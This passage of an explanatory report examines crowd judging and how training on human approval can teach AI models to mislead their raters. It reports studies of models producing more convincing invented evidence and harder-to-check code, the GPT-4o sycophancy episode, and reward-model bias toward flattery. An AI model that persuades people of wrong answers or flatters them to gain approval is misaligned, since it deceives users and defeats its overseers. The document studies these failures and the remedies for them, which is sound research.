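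A few experiments combined judges. In their first study, Parrish and colleagues had three workers answer each question, and the arguments were no more helpful to the majority of the three than to individuals. Bowman and colleagues combined four people's answers by multiplying the probabilities they assigned to each option. On the stories, combining answers added 1.4 points for people working alone and 9.2 points for people with the assistant. On the exam questions, it added 8.8 points for people alone and only 2.6 for people with the assistant. People with the assistant may have gained less on the exam questions because they all consulted the same model and picked up the same errors, but with 100 questions in each condition, the difference could also be chance.

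The combined vote gives stronger evidence that these people shared errors. With the assistant, it reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. The vote treated the four judgements as independent, so a wrong answer would have looked almost certain if all four people believed the same false explanation.

After the trial, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had judged the same debate independently. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. In the three conditions these people came from, 58.6% of individuals were right. If three people with that accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right 62.8% of the time, very close to the actual 62.5%. But with only 72 groups, the true accuracy of majority votes could be about 11 points higher or lower.

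Voting helped much less when people started with the same mistaken belief. Before the debate, each person had also said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether anyone has built a supersonic aircraft. The majority vote was right 83.3% of the time in groups where at least two of the three people began with the correct belief, but only 41.7% of the time where at least two began with the mistaken one. A developer could ask such a question and use the answers to put people with different starting beliefs on each panel, as long as enough of them begin with the right one.

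Discussing the debate did not make people more accurate. The 127 people in the deliberation condition were right 63.0% of the time before discussions of three to ten minutes and 62.2% of the time afterward. Collecting people's verdicts separately and combining them is cheaper and apparently just as accurate.

Discussion could do harm when all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed some copies to hold the correct general belief and others the mistaken one. In panels of three that did not have to agree, a lone copy with the correct belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone copy with the mistaken belief switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Requiring a unanimous verdict lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Using seven copies instead of three did not significantly improve any of the methods.

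Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did improve with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the researchers had also given these judges different personal backgrounds, so it's unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of backgrounds helped.

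## Training an AI on the crowd's approval

When raters reject an AI's answer in training, the developer changes the AI so that it writes fewer answers like that one. Over many rounds, the AI moves towards whatever its raters approve of, including mistakes they fail to notice. Ordinary crowdsourcing has no such step, and a worker on Mechanical Turk lost a few cents when a requester rejected a piece of work.

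### From ratings to a new model

A developer can collect ratings, fit a reward model to them, train the AI on the reward model's scores, and then repeat the cycle with the newly trained AI writing the answers to be rated.

A bad answer can earn a high score because the reward model has learned the raters' preferences badly, or because it has learned them accurately and the raters are wrong. In the first case, the model may give high scores to text that any rater would reject, and a developer can usually spot the problem by reading some of the answers it scores highly. Reading them helps much less when the raters are wrong, because the developer may find the same answers convincing.

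### How training changes a reviewer's error rate

In the earlier example, 1,000 answers include 40 ordinary errors and 10 convincing ones. The reviewer flags 85% of the ordinary errors but only 10% of the convincing ones, the same rate as for right answers, and approves the rest. In the simplest kind of training, the developer trains the next model to imitate the approved answers. Each kind of answer then becomes more or less common in proportion to its approval rate, which is 15% for ordinary errors and 90% for the other two kinds.

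| Model | Right answers | Ordinary errors | Convincing errors | Share of errors the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 950 | 40 | 10 | 30% |
| After one round | 983 | 7 | 10 | 60% |
| After two rounds | 988 | 1 | 10 | 82.5% |
| After three rounds | 989 | 0.2 | 10 | 89% |

Training cuts the number of errors from 50 to about 11. But the reviewer, though no less careful than before, now misses 89% of the remaining errors instead of 30%. A developer who measured the reviewer's error rate before training could no longer rely on that measurement.

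The number of convincing errors stays level because the reviewer approves them at exactly the same rate as right answers. Suppose the reviewer instead approved 95% of convincing errors, perhaps because right answers more often express doubt. The ratio of convincing errors to right answers would then grow by about 5.6% each round, and after 50 rounds convincing errors would make up 14% of all answers. Corrupted labels can also push a model toward convincing errors, but the reviewer in this example is honest.

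### An experiment with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

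For the reading task, they tried one reward model based on people's ratings of such arguments and another based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest of about 34 tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading task, with access to the passage and three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programming task, and they had ten minutes and could run the program. Judges earned more money for correct judgements.

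| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Mistaken judgements, before | Mistaken judgements, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, rated arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, although the models were hardly more accurate. The arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less and included more convincing invented evidence. Faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote. Judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not getting lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less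 when they were wrong.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems in the set-up. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward models never saw the stories. The language model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward could not favour an answer for being right.

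Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories and a newer model, using the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They tested only this setting out of the three and did not repeat the human judging. In the programming task, the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may partly explain why they became so hard to read.

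Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was a realistic part of the design. They are partly right, because an overseer often cannot tell whether an answer is true, and rewarding an AI for that overseer's approval will favour persuasive answers. But in the reading experiment the AI lacked the information too, so it had little chance of earning approval by being right. A capable AI will often know the right answer. The increases of 18 to 24 points are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people.

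### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

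OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used its memory of users, among other things, so it is hard to say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

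Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used to train the model, so it was unlikely to expose a flaw that users enjoyed. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users liked it, which it later called the wrong decision. It then began adding such a test and committed to blocking releases over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

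Reward models that learn from people's preferences often have a similar bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) adapted factual questions so that the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

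Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. A user who believes something false will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with them. ChatGPT and Chatbot Arena users rate replies to their own questions, but a developer can hire raters to judge replies to other people's questions. If the conjecture is right, hired raters are a safer source of training ratings than users, at least for factual questions.

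### Picking the version that voters like best

A developer can also adapt to a crowd without training on its votes, by building many versions of a model and releasing the one the crowd prefers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies did this on Chatbot Arena, which let them test unreleased models under anonymous names and did not make them publish every score. The paper counted 27 private models from Meta in early 2025, before it released Llama 4.

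Part of the advantage is luck. If the scores of 27 identical models had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answered that the difference between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is true, but a company that publishes only its highest score still benefits from errors of this size. LMArena also said that any company could test several versions and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

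The size of the advantage is disputed. From their simulations, Singh and colleagues report an advantage of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differ. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and most of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on it.

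Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, still allows private tests of several versions. It marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. These new votes should remove most of the effect of luck, because the new voters will not repeat the same random errors. But if a version scored well for a bad reason, such as flattering people, new voters will probably like it too.

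Companies can also train on the data they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Chatbot Arena. On a set of questions from the site, the copies' win rates against a Llama model were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On a test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement did not carry over. LMArena pointed out that an AI model had judged the answers to the site's questions, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would have responded.

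### New ratings and separate judges

One common remedy is to collect new ratings in every round, so that the reward model learns from the AI's current answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, with a large reward model standing in for the human raters. In the first round, long training eventually made the language model score much worse with the stand-in, even though the reward model used to train it scored it highly. Later rounds avoided this collapse, especially when the researchers trained the reward model on the ratings from every round so far.

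The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small gap remained after four. Restarting from the original language model each time was safest, because a model that had learned to exploit its reward model was hard to repair.

The experiment treated the stand-in's preferences as correct by definition. New ratings helped the reward models copy the rater more accurately, but the experiment could not test whether new ratings correct a rater's mistakes. In the table of training rounds above, the convincing errors remain even though the reviewer gives new verdicts every round and the developer learns from them perfectly.

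A developer can also test the AI with judges whose ratings were not used in training. These judges are likely to notice if the AI has learned the quirks of particular raters, but not if the same things mislead both groups. In a study by Wen and colleagues, the judges had not supplied the training ratings, yet they accepted more wrong answers after the AI was trained. Separate judges are more useful if they have something the training raters lacked, such as more time, the source documents or the results of running a program.

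### Staying close to the starting model

Training on human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The developer looks for the model that maximises

average reward − (1/*β*) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. A larger *β* means a weaker penalty. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward.

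Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user, training raises that rate to 40% when *β* is 1, 65% when *β* is 2 and 83% when *β* is 3. A strong penalty keeps the increase small but doesn't reverse it, and it also limits the improvements the developer wants.

Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement rises whenever the average of e^(*βr*) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. A few very high scores can therefore decide the result. Suppose 20% of answers agree at first, and corrections all score 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 6. Agreement falls to 15% with *β* at 0.5 but rises to 32% with *β* at 1. A short training run that looks safe may be a poor guide to the results of a longer one.

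The paper also works out the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract points for agreeing with a false belief. In the example where agreement earns one extra point, the correction is one point. Applying the correction requires detecting agreement and knowing which beliefs are false. A developer can know that for common misconceptions, but not for questions that no overseer can answer.

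### Rewarding steps and checkable answers

Raters can also reward the steps of an answer, not just its result. A rater who sees only the end of a long calculation may reward a lucky guess, while one who checks each line is more likely to find the mistake. Suppose checking the steps lowers the approval rate for convincing errors from 90% to 40% and leaves the other rates unchanged. The 10 convincing errors in the running example would fall to about 5 after one round and 2 after two.

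The rater's approval still decides the reward, so the AI may learn to write steps that each look right but aren't. Faults that appear only when the steps are combined can also get through, as they did in Soylent. The method is safer where software can check a step, because the reward for that step then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Leike described an OpenAI experiment that trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check. It used school mathematics problems with known answers. One model earned rewards for solving problems correctly and convincing a small checking model. Another earned rewards for convincing the checker that wrong solutions were correct. The checker learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

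As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions faster and more accurately. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, people became less accurate. This suggests that even a perfectly accurate reward can produce work that is hard to oversee. But the model trained to write checkable solutions solved far fewer problems than it could have. For tasks without known answers, the developer would also have to hope that the model's clear writing carries over.

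### Learning what the raters meant

A capable model might learn what its raters were trying to reward instead of copying their mistakes. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. In an OpenAI experiment that Leike presented in 2024, a small model stood in for the human rater. The researchers trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a larger model on those labels. They compared the larger model with the small one and a copy of the larger model trained on correct answers.

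How well this works should depend on the kind of mistakes in the labels. If the small model mislabels a random 30% of every type of question, the most common label for each type is still correct, and the larger model can learn the right pattern. But if the small model gets every question on one topic wrong and the rest right, its labels follow a consistent but false rule for that topic. The larger model can learn this rule too, unless its earlier training leads it to a better one.

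On a range of language tasks, the larger model did better than the small model that had labelled its training data, even when the larger model's original training had used about 10,000 times as much computing. However, it hardly improved on the small model at predicting which answers people prefer, which is the reward model's job. Leike took this as some evidence that ordinary human feedback will stop working well once models become more capable than their raters, but stressed that this is an argument by analogy, because people differ from small models.

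### Using the crowd only to audit

A developer can keep the crowd's verdicts out of training and use them only to measure how good the AI is. In the running example, the reviewer flags 70% of errors and 10% of right answers, so the developer can estimate the error rate as

(share of answers flagged − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1)

The reviewer flags 130 of the 1,000 answers, which gives the correct figure of 5%. If the developer then halved both kinds of error in the AI's answers without using these verdicts, the reviewer would flag 115, and the formula would correctly give 2.5%.

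After three rounds of training on the reviewer's approval, however, the reviewer flags about 100 answers. The formula then gives an error rate of about 0.02%, but the real rate is 1.1%. The estimate is too low because training has removed the errors the reviewer notices and kept the others. More reviewers of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

An AI's obvious errors can also disappear first for reasons other than training on the crowd's approval, so even a crowd that only audits needs new test questions as the AI improves. But auditing does not reward the AI for convincing errors, so the reviewers' measured error rates should stay useful for longer.

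Auditing is hard to keep separate from training. A developer who changes the AI after each failed audit, and tries again until it passes, is also selecting for the auditors' approval. This selection is usually much weaker than training. A pass or fail gives at most one bit of information, and choosing the best of 27 versions gives fewer than five bits, while 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers can give up to 100,000. But the selection adds up over many attempts, especially if the developer sees which answers the auditors rejected.

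Those rejected answers are also some of the most useful examples for improving the AI, so leaving them out of training limits how much it improves. The developer can pay two groups of reviewers, using the errors that one group finds for training and the other group only for audits. The auditors should have more time and better evidence than the training group, and they need new questions for each audit.
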